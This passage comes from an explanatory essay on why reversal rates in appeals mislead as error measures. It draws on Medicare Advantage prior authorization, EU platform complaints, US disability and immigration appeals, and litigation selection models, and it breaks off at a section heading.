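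For an audit, the more serious problem is that the rule doesn't require insurers to publish how many denials people appealed. Without an appeal rate, a reversal rate can't show what share of denials the insurer eventually changed. The template that came with the first reports, CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, "highly" recommends counts but doesn't require them. A July 2026 update calls them "expected". A proposal from April (CMS, 2026) would require counts alongside percentages and add the requests that remain denied after appeal. It still wouldn't break the figures down by service, although CMS plans to require more detailed reports from Medicare Advantage insurers starting with the 2027 plan year.

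### Complaints against online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to content moderation. Online platforms must report how many complaints users make about moderation decisions, how many of those decisions they reverse, and the disputes that users take to certified outside bodies. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million challenged decisions, of which platforms reversed 30%. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

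Platforms now report their numbers in a common template. *DSA appeals*, Kieran Maynard's blog analysis of the reports for the second half of 2025, finds that platforms reversed about four decisions in ten. Maynard warns that platforms define "complaint" differently and that five services account for nearly all the complaints. A change in how one of them counts could therefore look like a change across Europe.

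These records have an advantage over benefit appeals because people can challenge errors in both directions. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* explains that users can go to an outside body if a platform restricts their content or leaves up content they reported. The second kind of complaint challenges an approval, and benefit records almost never contain such challenges.

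A single reversal rate combines the two kinds, which may have very different outcomes. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the system by reporting content it considered illegal. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, says that 24% of HateAid's internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. HateAid chose the content, so these rates don't represent complaints in general. Still, someone who knew only the 30% figure would have expected more of HateAid's complaints to succeed.

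Many disputes are also filed but never decided. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body in Dublin, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. About 3,300 were within its scope, and it issued around 1,500 decisions. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) says that it overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. Those reversals were only a little over a tenth of the disputes it received. Its caseload has since grown to more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, Courthouse News reports.

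The Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions that users could have challenged, so the 50 million reversals could be a large or a tiny share of all moderation decisions.

### The range that an appeal record allows

When the appeal rate is available, an auditor can work out how many denials might have been wrong, even without knowing anything about the ones nobody appealed. As before, let *a* be the appeal rate and *r* the reversal rate. Let *u* be the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Suppose for the moment that reviewers are always right, so that a reversal marks a wrongful denial and an upheld denial was correct. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

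*e* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

The first term covers the appealed denials and the second covers the rest. Since *u* is a share, it must lie between 0 and 1.

1. If every unappealed denial was correct, *u* = 0 and *e* = *ar*. For Medicare Advantage in 2024 this is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%.
2. If every unappealed denial was wrong, *u* = 1 and *e* = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). This is 1 − 0.115 × 0.193, or 97.8%.

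So somewhere between 9.3% and 97.8% of the denials were wrong. The width of this range is 1 − *a*, here 88.5 percentage points, whatever the reversal rate. A higher reversal rate raises both ends equally, so only a higher appeal rate can narrow the range.

If we also assume that people who appeal have cases at least as strong as those who don't, *u* can't be greater than *r*, so *e* can't be either, and the ceiling falls to 80.7%. This assumption seems reasonable if people appeal because they expect to win, but it could fail if those with the best claims are too ill to appeal.

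The 9.3% floor also assumes that every reversed denial was wrong. If some reversals rest on records the insurer didn't have when it first decided, and the auditor doesn't count those denials as wrong, the floor is lower.

Two plans from the same insurer show how much the appeal rate matters. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials of standard requests, 152 appeals and 147 reversals. Select Health's *2025 MEDICAID CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 1,825 denials, 1,027 appeals and 461 reversals.

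| | Appealed | Reversed | Floor | Ceiling | Ceiling if appellants' cases are at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% | 80.7% |
| Select Health, Medicare contract | 6.2% | 97% | 6% | 99.8% | 97% |
| Select Health, Medicaid | 56% | 45% | 25% | 69% | 45% |

The Medicaid plan reversed a quarter of all its denials and the Medicare contract only 6%, even though the Medicare contract's reversal rate on appeal was more than twice as high. The Medicare contract could still have the higher error rate, because its range of possible error rates includes the Medicaid plan's entire range.

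The extra assumption can also leave most of the uncertainty in place. Suppose two systems each issue 1,000 denials, receive 100 appeals and reverse 80 of them:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 100 | 600 |
| Wrongful denials appealed and reversed | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongful denials never appealed | 20 | 520 |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 20 | 20 |
| Published appeal rate | 10% | 10% |
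| Published reversal rate | 80% | 80% |

The two systems have the same published rates, but System B makes six times as many mistakes. Both satisfy the assumption about appellants, since 80% of the appealed denials were wrong, compared with 2% of the unappealed ones in System A and 58% in System B. Collecting the same statistics for another ten years wouldn't reveal this difference, but reading 50 randomly chosen unappealed files from each system probably would, because about one file from System A and about 29 from System B would contain a wrongful denial.

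### Deciding a random sample again

The inspector general's 2022 review did something close to this for Medicare Advantage. It covered 15 of the largest insurers, which had nearly 80% of all members. The staff randomly sampled 250 of these insurers' prior authorization denials from the first week of June 2019, and 247 were usable. They sampled proportionally fewer from the insurers with the most denials, to limit the records requested from them, and weighted the results to correct for this. Each sampled denial represented about 104 denials at the two insurers with the most denials and about 21 at the nine with the fewest.

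Experts in Medicare's coverage and billing rules read the files first. Cases that depended on medical need then went to a physician. If that physician thought the treatment was necessary, or wanted to discuss the case, a panel of three physicians had to agree that it was necessary before the reviewers counted it as such. If the physician thought the treatment was unnecessary and didn't want to discuss the case, the reviewers counted the denial as correct. The panel could therefore catch a mistaken finding that treatment was necessary but would rarely catch the opposite mistake, so the final estimate is probably slightly low.

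The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error, is 8.9% to 19.3%. In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain no such limit, and the physicians concluded that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane.

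In the same year, by KFF's count, members and their doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those. If the reversal rate is taken as 80%, the appeal record is consistent with anywhere from 6% to 98.5% of denials being wrong. The random sample narrows this to a range about ten percentage points wide, near the bottom. Treating the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated errors by a factor of six. Insurers denied 5.7% of requests in 2019, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Plans Denied a Larger Share of Prior Authorization Requests* (2024), so wrongful denials would be a little under 1% of all requests.

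The HHS Office of Inspector General estimates that the 15 insurers wrongly denied 1,631 requests that week and reversed only 343 of these denials, about a fifth, within three months. Every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed was reversed.

The sample also casts some doubt on the floor. If every reversal corrected a wrongful denial, about 6% of sampled denials should have been both wrong and later reversed. The estimate was 2.8%, with an interval from 1.4% to 5.7%. The comparison is loose because the sample covers one week and counts only reversals within three months. But the lower estimate would make sense if many successful appeals supplied something missing from the original request.

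The review was also limited by its reliance on records that the insurers supplied. It counted a denial as wrong if traditional Medicare would probably have approved the request, even if the denial didn't break the rules for private insurers. Many of the denials followed an insurer's own clinical criteria, such as requiring an x-ray before a more advanced scan. CMS's guidance at the time was so vague that the inspector general couldn't tell whether some of these criteria were allowed. The sample contained too few wrongful denials to estimate how common each cause was, and it included no approvals.

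An older study of US disability claims did include approvals. For a 1969 book, the sociologist Saad Nagi had a team of medical professionals, independent of SSA, assess 2,454 applicants for disability benefits, then compared the team's conclusions with SSA's decisions. *Disability Insurance* (Low and Pistaferri, 2019) summarises the results: by the team's assessment, about 48% of the applicants SSA had denied were disabled, and about 19% of those it had approved were not.

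Appeal statistics from roughly the same period leave room for that finding. Dixon (1972), in *The Welfare State and Mass Justice*, prints SSA's caseload for fiscal year 1971. SSA denied 364,000 initial claims because it found the applicant not disabled. It processed 128,000 reconsiderations, approving 48,000, and 37,000 hearings, approving 16,000. If these were all the same group of cases, the floor would be 64,000 out of 364,000, or 18%. Another 64,000 claimants would have appealed and lost, which puts the ceiling at 82%. With the assumption that appellants have the stronger cases, the ceiling drops to 50%, just above Nagi's 48%. (These are rough figures, because SSA counted the cases it processed that year rather than following one group of applicants. Some of the reconsiderations may also have concerned technical denials.)

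Nagi's percentages have two different denominators that are easy to confuse. Applied to SSA's 1971 caseload, they would give about 175,000 wrongful denials and 75,000 wrongful approvals. Wrongful denials would be 48% of all medical denials, but a disabled applicant's chance of being wrongly denied would have been only 35%, because many disabled applicants were among the 395,000 approved.

The sample was about ten times as large as the inspector general's, so sampling error is less of a concern than the standard of judgement. The legal test is whether a person can do any substantial work, and competent doctors can disagree about that, so a different team might have found a different error rate. The results are also a poor guide to today's programme, because SSI didn't exist until 1974 and a 1984 law relaxed the admission criteria, which brought in many more people with mental and musculoskeletal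 conditions that are hard to verify.

Later researchers have mostly used surveys that ask people whether they can work, which is much cheaper than having doctors examine them. Benítez-Silva and colleagues concluded in 2004 that over 40% of people receiving disability benefits were not limited in their ability to work. That figure covers everyone on the rolls, including people who recovered after a correct award, so it should be higher than Nagi's 19% even if SSA's decisions were no worse. Low and Pistaferri also point out that people forget when they applied or what happened, and that some waves of one major survey asked about applications only if the person reported a disability, which hides wrongful approvals. Using SSA's own records avoids the memory problem, but Low and Pistaferri still find that noise in people's reports of their limitations makes the error rates look too high.

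The two independent reviews, though flawed, suggest very different error rates among denials that were never appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the 2019 figures imply that roughly 8% to 11% of unappealed denials were wrong, depending on how many reversals corrected real errors. Over 80% of appealed denials were reversed. If Nagi's 48% held for SSA's 1971 disability caseload, about 47% of the unappealed denials would have been wrong, compared with 50% of the appealed ones.

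## Modelling who appeals

If an auditor can't read a random sample of files, one way to judge how unappealed denials differ from appealed ones is to model who appeals.

### When only the claimant decides

Suppose a refused claimant would win an appeal with probability *q*. Winning is worth *B*, and appealing imposes a burden *C* in money, time and stress. The claimant appeals when *qB* > *C*, or *q* > *h*, where *h* = *C*/*B* is the burden as a share of the benefit.

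Suppose also that claimants know their chances, and that these are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone with a chance above *h* appeals, so the appeal rate is 1 − *h*. The reversal rate is the average chance among those people, which is (1 + *h*)/2. For 1,000 denials this gives:

| Cost as a share of the benefit | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 800 | 480 | 60% |
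| 0.6 | 400 | 320 | 80% |

Raising the cost of appealing from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the reversal rate from 60% to 80%. The first decisions stay the same, but the outcome is worse because 160 people who would have won no longer appeal. Someone who watched only the reversal rate would wrongly think the first decisions had got worse.

Comparing the last two rows also shows how strong the missing appeals were. Making it harder to appeal removed 400 appeals and 160 reversals, so the people who dropped out would have won 40% of the time. An auditor can make the same calculation whenever something outside the system changes how hard it is to appeal. If a simpler form brings in 1,000 extra appeals and 700 extra reversals, many bad denials were going unappealed under the old form. If it brings in only 50 extra reversals, the people the old form put off mostly had weak cases.

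Because *h* is the cost of appealing divided by the amount at stake, people with more at stake will appeal with weaker cases. If an appeal costs $500, someone refused $1,000 needs at least a 50% chance of winning to make it worthwhile, while someone refused $10,000 needs only 5%. If the chances of winning were spread evenly from 0 to 100% in both groups, the reversal rates would be 75% and 52.5%. This is another reason not to compare reversal rates across different kinds of services.

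The even spread is assumed only for convenience, and real figures don't fit it well. It implies a reversal rate of 1 − *a*/2, where *a* is the appeal rate. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, that would be 94%, but the actual rate was 80.7%. For Select Health's Medicaid plan, it would be 72%, but the actual rate was 45%. The gap is largest for Kaiser, where members and their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials. That implies a reversal rate of 99%, but they won only 51% of their appeals.

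Strong cases may be scarcer among denials than they would be under an even spread, or people may be poor judges of their own chances. If they had no idea of their chances and appealed at random, the reversal rate would stay at 50% however many appealed.

Making appeals harder can even lower the reversal rate if the people with the best claims find appealing hardest. Suppose 100 very ill claimants each have an 80% chance of winning, and the burden of appealing equals 78% of what winning is worth to them. Another 100 healthier claimants each have a 40% chance and a burden of 30%. All 200 appeal, and 60% of them win. If both burdens rise by 5 percentage points, the very ill stop appealing and the reversal rate falls to 40%.

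### When both sides can settle

In a lawsuit, the defendant also has a say in whether the case goes on. George Priest and Benjamin Klein modelled this in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), one of the most cited articles in law. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), set out the model, which works like this:

1. Each dispute has a position on a line, according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the case lies.
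2. The legal standard is a point on the same line. The plaintiff would win every case at or to the right of it and lose every case to the left.
3. Both sides know where the standard is, but they see the position of their own case with some random error. Each side turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win.
4. The case goes to trial if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant. Let *P*₁ be the plaintiff's estimate of that probability and *P*₂ the defendant's, *J* the damages, *T* the two sides' combined cost of a trial and *S* their combined cost of settling. They go to trial when *P*₁ − *P*₂ > (*T* − *S*)/*J*.

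If damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $15,000 and a settlement costs each side $5,000, the right-hand side is 0.2. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, and the defendant thinks it lies one standard deviation (a typical error) to the left of it. The plaintiff then estimates a 50% chance of winning and won't settle for less than $40,000. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16% and won't pay more than $26,000, so they go to trial.

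If both estimates move well to the right but stay the same distance apart, the plaintiff's becomes 99.9% and the defendant's 97.7%. The plaintiff will take anything above $89,900 and the defendant will pay up to $107,700, so they settle. An error that causes serious disagreement about a close case therefore causes almost none about a clear one.

As both sides' estimates improve, the only cases that still go to trial are those very close to the standard. About half of these fall on each side of it, so plaintiffs win about half. Moving the standard changes which cases are close, but they still split evenly. Priest and Klein therefore expected win rates to stay constant "regardless of changes in the underlying standards applied" (quoted in Lee and Klerman, 2016, *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*). If that were true of benefit appeals, a harsh agency and a generous one would both lose about half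 their hearings, and an auditor could learn nothing about strictness from their loss rates.

Priest and Klein made an exception for cases where one side has more at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may lose a reputation as well as the damages, and so will pay extra to settle any case the doctor seems likely to lose. Plaintiffs then win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial.

### Any win rate is possible

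Other economists assumed that only one side knows its chances of winning, rather than that both sides are equally uncertain. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that, under this assumption, trials can produce any win rate, depending on the mix of cases.

An invented example shows why. Damages are again $100,000, a trial costs each side $5,000, and settling is free. Half the defendants would lose at trial 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Each defendant knows which group they are in, but the plaintiff doesn't. The plaintiff does best by demanding $95,000, the most the first group will pay to settle. The second group refuses and goes to trial, where plaintiffs win 10% of cases. If the second group would lose 60% of the time instead, the plaintiff's best demand is still $95,000, but plaintiffs win 60% of trials.

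So a win rate's distance from 50% doesn't show whether decisions are balanced or biased. Win rates are still informative, though. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) argues that selection reduces the effect of a legal change on the win rate but doesn't remove it. This holds in Priest and Klein's model, under plausible assumptions, and in the standard models where one side knows more than the other.

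The win rate at trial reaches exactly 50% only in the limit where predictions are perfect and every case settles, which would leave no trials to count. Priest and Klein thought US courts were close to this limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial. But judges decide many of the other cases on motions. A better estimate is that about two-thirds of US cases settle, and in other countries the share is often 20% or less.

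A study of employment discrimination suits by Peter Siegelman and John Donohue supports the idea of partial selection. They expected suits to be weaker in recessions, when workers who lose a job struggle to find another and are more likely to sue. The plaintiffs' win rate fell, whereas it would have stayed the same if selection completely hid the quality of cases. A change in a reversal rate therefore gives an auditor some evidence of an underlying change, but the direction of that change is harder to infer. Lee and Klerman note that in one version of the model, when both sides predict very accurately, a legal change that favours plaintiffs can lower their win rate.

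Two rates together give more information than either one alone. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared how often cases went to trial with how often plaintiffs won, across judges and types of case. Win rates were close to 50% where trials were rare and varied widely where trials were common. Waldfogel used this pattern to estimate the legal standard, how unequal the stakes were and how uncertain the outcomes were. The results depend on Priest and Klein's model being roughly right, but the approach is useful for audits, where the appeal rate can replace the trial rate and the reversal rate can replace the plaintiff win rate.

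### Are contested cases the stronger ones?

Testing for selection directly means finding out who would have won the cases that settled. Klerman and Lee describe three attempts.

David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Only 10% of claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. Claims without an error were therefore overrepresented at trial, and someone who relied on trial records would have underestimated how often claims were justified.

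Klerman's own study compared jury verdicts in medieval cases that the parties had settled with verdicts in cases they had kept fighting. In the early thirteenth century, people who brought private criminal prosecutions could settle them. Judges later stopped respecting these settlements and took a jury's verdict anyway, which probably surprised the parties for a while. The contested cases were stronger, with juries finding 82% of defendants guilty, compared with 37% in the settled cases.

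The third study found little or no selection. Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee used confidential statements that New York City lawyers file when a case closes. The amounts that plaintiffs received in settlements closely matched what trials paid on average, once the researchers allowed for the chance of losing. (Strong claims for small injuries can be worth as much as weak claims for large ones, so matching amounts don't prove that the claims had equal merit.)

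The earlier assumption that appellants have the stronger cases can also fail because the other side may pay to settle the strongest claims, as the malpractice files show.

Appeals from civil trials raise a related problem, because either side may appeal a loss. In a 2001 study of US federal courts, Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg found that defendants who appealed after a jury trial won a reversal 31% of the time, compared with 13% for plaintiffs. Selection may explain the gap, since defendants who appeal only their strongest cases will win more often than plaintiffs who appeal weaker ones, even before a neutral court. The other possible explanation is that appeal judges think juries favour plaintiffs, and so look harder for mistakes in verdicts for plaintiffs.

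Clermont and Eisenberg concluded that selection alone couldn't explain the gap, partly because defendants' advantage was greatest after jury trials. This is suggestive, but the cases juries decide may differ from those judges decide alone. If juries do lean towards plaintiffs, the extra scrutiny on appeal would be correcting errors rather than adding a bias.

### When the agency gives in early

Benefit appeals involve much less bargaining than lawsuits. A US disability hearing normally has no government lawyer to bargain with. But in Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions can change its decision after a claimant appeals and before the tribunal hears the case. If the new decision is better for the claimant, the appeal "lapses" and never appears in the tribunal's results.

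The one-sided model can include this. Suppose again that claimants appeal when their chance is above 0.2, and that the agency concedes any appeal whose chance of success is above some level. For 1,000 denials:

| Agency concedes above | Conceded | Heard | Won at the hearing | Reversal rate at hearings | Appeals that succeed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 800 | 480 | 60% | 60% |
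| 0.8 | 200 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 400 | 160 | 40% | 70% |

As the agency concedes more cases, its record at hearings looks better, even though more of its first decisions change. The middle row happens to produce Priest and Klein's 50% because the cost of appealing deters people with weak cases and the agency concedes the strong ones, but other cut-offs would give other rates.

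The UK figures quoted earlier are consistent with DWP conceding many appeals. Claimants appealed 7% of first decisions on PIP, and tribunals overturned 3%. Since claimants win 65% of hearings, tribunals can have ruled on only about 4.6% of first decisions (3% divided by 0.65). About a third of appeals therefore had no verdict. Some of these lapsed because DWP conceded, and others were withdrawn, thrown out or still waiting.

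The share of appeals that succeeded could be anywhere from 43%, if DWP conceded none of the missing appeals, to 77%, if it conceded all of them. The 65% figure is compatible with either. These estimates are rough because the percentages are rounded and may not cover exactly the same decisions, so the missing share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of lapsed appeals and add them to the tribunal's reversals.

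The 80.7% reversal rate in Medicare Advantage covers appeals that the insurer itself decides, so every reversal it counts is something like a concession. An insurer could lower the rate by upholding more denials on appeal, without improving its first decisions.

### Harsh judges and missing appeals

US immigration courts show most clearly how badly a reversal rate can mislead. Their judges, who work for the Department of Justice, decide whether the government may deport someone. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and the immigrant can then go to a federal appeals court. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, so over many cases they should all see a similar mix. If one judge orders far more deportations than the others, the difference is due to the judge.

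Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, used this to test whether appeals correct the harshest judges. He got the data from an internal government database through a freedom of information request. According to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015), he followed over two million cases from the early 1990s to 2014, excluding those of detained immigrants.

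In some courts, an immigrant's chance of deportation varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on the judge, according to *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015), a summary by the law firm Fragomen. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues. The Board and the federal courts did not reverse these judges more often, as we would expect if appeals were correcting unusual harshness.

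Hausman attributes this to the speed of harsh judges, whose cases can end months or even years sooner than those of lenient judges. Lawyers cost thousands of dollars, so an immigrant with less time is less likely to find one, and immigrants without lawyers rarely appeal. "Those who get deported quickly never find a lawyer and therefore never appeal," Hausman told Stanford News. As a result, the Board reviews a disproportionate number of the lenient judges' cases.

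Invented numbers show how this can hide a large difference. Two judges in the same court each decide 100 cases:

| | Patient judge | Impatient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deportation orders | 30 | 90 |
| Appeals | 20 | 10 |
| Reversals | 4 | 2 |
| Reversal rate | 20% | 20% |
| Appeal rate | 67% | 11% |
| Reversals as a share of all orders | 13% | 2% |

The impatient judge orders three times as many deportations as the other judge, but has the same reversal rate and half as many reversals. A supervisor who ranked judges by fewest reversals would put the impatient judge first. The low appeal rate is the warning sign, because random assignment makes it unlikely that this judge drew weaker cases.

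Random assignment shows that the judges differ, but it can't show which of them is right. The lenient judge might be letting people stay who have no right to. (Judges with equal approval rates can disagree too, as Norris (2017) found for Canadian refugee appeals in *Judicial Errors*.) In Hausman's result, the stricter judges are also faster, so we can't tell how much of the difference in outcomes would disappear if they only slowed down.

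The appeal rules make the problem worse. An immigrant who appeals a judge's refusal to grant more time must show that the refusal affected the outcome. But the people it harmed most never found a lawyer and never appealed. As Hausman points out, the people who can produce good evidence of harm usually suffered least from it. He suggests that the Board review a random sample of cases in addition to those appealed, as SSA already does.

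Some kinds of error may never reach a reviewer. One example from Hausman (2024) is the asylum application, which immigrants must complete in English. More than 85% of people in immigration court have limited English, and appeals must be in English too. Hausman found no federal appeals court decision on whether the government must translate the form. In a case about whether children are entitled to a lawyer provided by the government, a federal court reasoned that such claims could reach it through ordinary appeals, because one such appeal was pending. An expert report in the same case had counted nearly 7,000 deportation orders against unaccompanied children in a few years. The pending appeal later ended without a ruling on whether children have a right to a lawyer.

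Hausman's data end in 2014, and appeals have probably become more selective since then. The share of people in immigration court who had a lawyer fell from 61% in 2017 to 18% in 2025. In February 2026, the government also issued new rules for appeals to the Board, which CGRS, a refugee rights centre, says will cause undue hardship to people who want a judge's decision reviewed.

### Shifting representation at random

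Immigrants with lawyers are three to eight times as likely to get permission to stay as those without, but this comparison can't show how lawyers affect appeals. Lawyers may prefer strong cases, and people with strong cases may try harder to find a lawyer. Random assignment can separate these effects, as with the simpler appeal form suggested earlier.

For *Legal Representation in Immigration Courts* (2025), Benson, Coviello and colleagues recruited 83 volunteers, mostly law students, and each week randomly assigned those available to judges in New York City's three immigration courts. The volunteers introduced themselves and sat quietly through the hearings. The trial ran from July 2023 to May 2024, and the main analysis covers 108,094 first hearings at which the immigrant had no lawyer.

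Many volunteer observers never reached their assigned hearing, often because the schedule changed or they couldn't get into the building. Assigning an observer raised the chance that one was present by only about 34 percentage points. It also added 2 points to the share of hearings that judges adjourned so that the immigrant could look for a lawyer. Dividing 2 by 0.34 gives the effect of an observer who turned up, about 6 points. Judges adjourned 32% of hearings for this reason overall, so 6 points is a relative increase of about 19%.

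By April 2025, an observer's presence had also raised the share of immigrants who found a lawyer by 4.1 percentage points, or 13.7%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that run from just above zero to about 12 points for adjournments and 8 points for lawyers.

Some observers also told the judge that the court's administration knew they were there. Only this message had a statistically significant effect on adjournments, which Benson and colleagues take as a sign that judges respond to being monitored. But the difference between the two messages was small and could easily have arisen by chance.

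Observers raised the adjournment rate by about 10 points among judges who already granted more adjournments than the median judge, and had no detectable effect on the other judges. So the trial may have widened the gap Hausman described between judges, and it did little for the immigrants whose appeals were most likely to be missing.

An auditor could extend this design by comparing appeals and reversals in cases with and without an assigned observer. The two groups should have equal merit on average, so any extra reversals would come from errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The comparison would have to account for the observers' effect on judges' decisions as well as on immigrants' access to lawyers. More lawyers might not produce more reversals. When researchers randomly offered law students' help to people appealing over unemployment benefits, the offer lengthened cases but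 had no significant effect on who won.

Benson and colleagues couldn't yet report final outcomes because more than half the cases were still open. Even when those cases close, the trial may be too small to reveal much about appeals. The volunteers sat in on about 7,600 first hearings, which equates to roughly 300 extra people with lawyers, and only some of those people will lose and appeal.

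## Judging what a reversal says about the first decision

A reversal shows that a reviewer disagreed with the first decision. It is good evidence that the first decision was wrong if the reviewer had the same evidence, applied the same rule, considered the claimant's circumstances as of the same date, decides more accurately than the first decision maker and has nothing to gain from the result. Few appeal systems meet all these conditions.

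### When a reversal shows an error

US disability hearings don't meet the condition about evidence because they are designed to start afresh and admit new records. The Administrative Conference of the United States (1987), in *State Level Determinations in Social Security Disability Cases*, therefore calls "appeal" a misnomer for them. A state examiner who refused a claim on a file with little evidence may have decided correctly. If the agency was responsible for finding the missing records, it may still be at fault, but for failing to investigate rather than for misjudging the claim.

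The rules can differ too. A state examiner has to follow SSA's operating manual, while a judge works from the statute, regulations and published rulings. When a judge grants a claim that the examiner had to refuse under the manual, any mistake is in the manual.

The date matters because people's health changes. A US judge can consider how the claimant's condition has worsened since the denial, but a British tribunal can't. In *RN v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the benefit tribunals, sent back a PIP claim that DWP had decided in October 2023. It told the new tribunal to ignore anything that was not yet true on that date. The Upper Tribunal explained in *MT v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* that later evidence is admissible only if it relates to the claimant's circumstances at the time of the decision. A doctor's letter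 from 2024 would count if it described how far the claimant could walk in October 2023, but not if it described the effects of a fall in January 2024.

A little arithmetic shows why the reviewer's accuracy matters. Let *w* be the share of appealed denials that were wrong, *s* the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrong denial, and *f* the chance that the reviewer reverses a correct one. The share of reversals that correct an error is then

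*ws* / [*ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*].

If 30% of the appealed denials were wrong, three reviewers might produce these results:

| Reviewer | *s* | *f* | Reversal rate | Reversals that correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.05 | 32% | 89% |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.2 | 38% | 63% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 30% |

The reviewer who tosses a coin has the highest reversal rate, but those reversals are no evidence that the first decisions were wrong, because a denial this reviewer overturns is no more likely to be wrong than any other appealed denial.

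A reviewer with a stake in the result errs in a predictable direction. An insurer that hears appeals against its own denials saves money by upholding them, so its reversals are better evidence of error than its refusals to reverse are of accuracy. (This is less true if the insurer gives in whenever fighting an appeal would cost more than paying the claim.)

### Fresh decisions and deferential review

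Some reviewers decide the case afresh. Others ask only whether the first decision was lawful or reasonable, and if it was, they let it stand even when they would have decided differently. A PIP claimant can face both kinds of review: the first tribunal decides the claim afresh, while the Upper Tribunal looks for errors of law in what that tribunal did. The Upper Tribunal said in *KT v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* that its primary task does not include substituting its own view on whether the claimant should get PIP.

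Suppose a reviewer reads 100 denials and thinks 60 are right, 25 are wrong but defensible, and 15 are unreasonable. If the reviewer decides the cases afresh, they reverse 40. Under a deferential standard, the same reviewer reverses only the 15 unreasonable denials. If the rules allow only a remand, the reversal rate is zero until someone decides those 15 cases again.

SSA's Appeals Council has reviewed judges' decisions in two ways. It normally checks the decisions rather than replacing them, and a paper published by CRFB, a US budget think tank, cites SSA figures from 2016 showing a remand rate of 14% and a reversal rate of 1%. For a study in 1981, the Council decided a sample of cases afresh and approved 21% of the claims that judges had denied. The two sets of cases are 35 years apart, and the later set comes only from people who asked for a review, so the kind of review may not explain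 the whole difference.

### The Bellmon review

Congress ordered that study in 1980, through the Bellmon amendment, to find out why judges were overturning so many denials. Judges had handled about 34,000 Disability Insurance cases in 1970 and 172,000 in 1980, and the share they approved had risen from 42% to 58%.

SSA published the results in *The Bellmon Report* (1982). The agency took a random sample of 3,600 decisions that judges had made between September 1980 and January 1981, and weighted the results to represent all such decisions. Two SSA units then decided the cases again without meeting the claimants or knowing what the judges had decided. The Office of Assessment, working with staff doctors, applied the manual that binds state agencies. The Appeals Council applied the same rules as the judges. The Council had time for only 2,183 cases, so it reviewed nearly all of those in which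 the Office had disagreed with the judge and about a sixth of the others.

| Who decided | Rules | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| The original judges | Judges' | 64% |
| Appeals Council | Judges' | 48% |
| Office of Assessment | State agencies' | 13% |

State agencies had already denied all of these claims, so the same denials had a reversal rate of 64%, 48% or 13%, depending on who reviewed them and under which rules.

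Part of the gap came from differences in the rules. The manual defined a "not severe" impairment more broadly than the regulations did, and the Office rejected 39% of the claims on that ground, while judges rejected 11%. Many judges gave considerable weight to a treating doctor's opinion that the patient was disabled, whereas state agencies relied on a government doctor's reading of the medical findings. Judges also approved 28% of the cases, and the Office 0.4%, for reasons that state agencies could not use or rarely used, such as severe pain or being unable to do even sedentary work. Judges would still have approved many of these claims without those categories, because an informal SSA study found that most claims in the largest category might have qualified in another way.

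But the judges and the Appeals Council also disagreed with each other, though they applied the same rules. The Council refused 37% of the claims that judges had approved and approved 21% of those that judges had refused, so they disagreed in about 31% of all cases. The Council never met the claimants, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even when both approved a claim, they often had different reasons. Of the claimants whom judges approved because their condition matched SSA's list of disabling impairments, the Council approved only 41% on the same basis. With this much room for judgement, a reversal by one competent reviewer is weak evidence that the first decision was wrong.

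### Removing the evidence step by step

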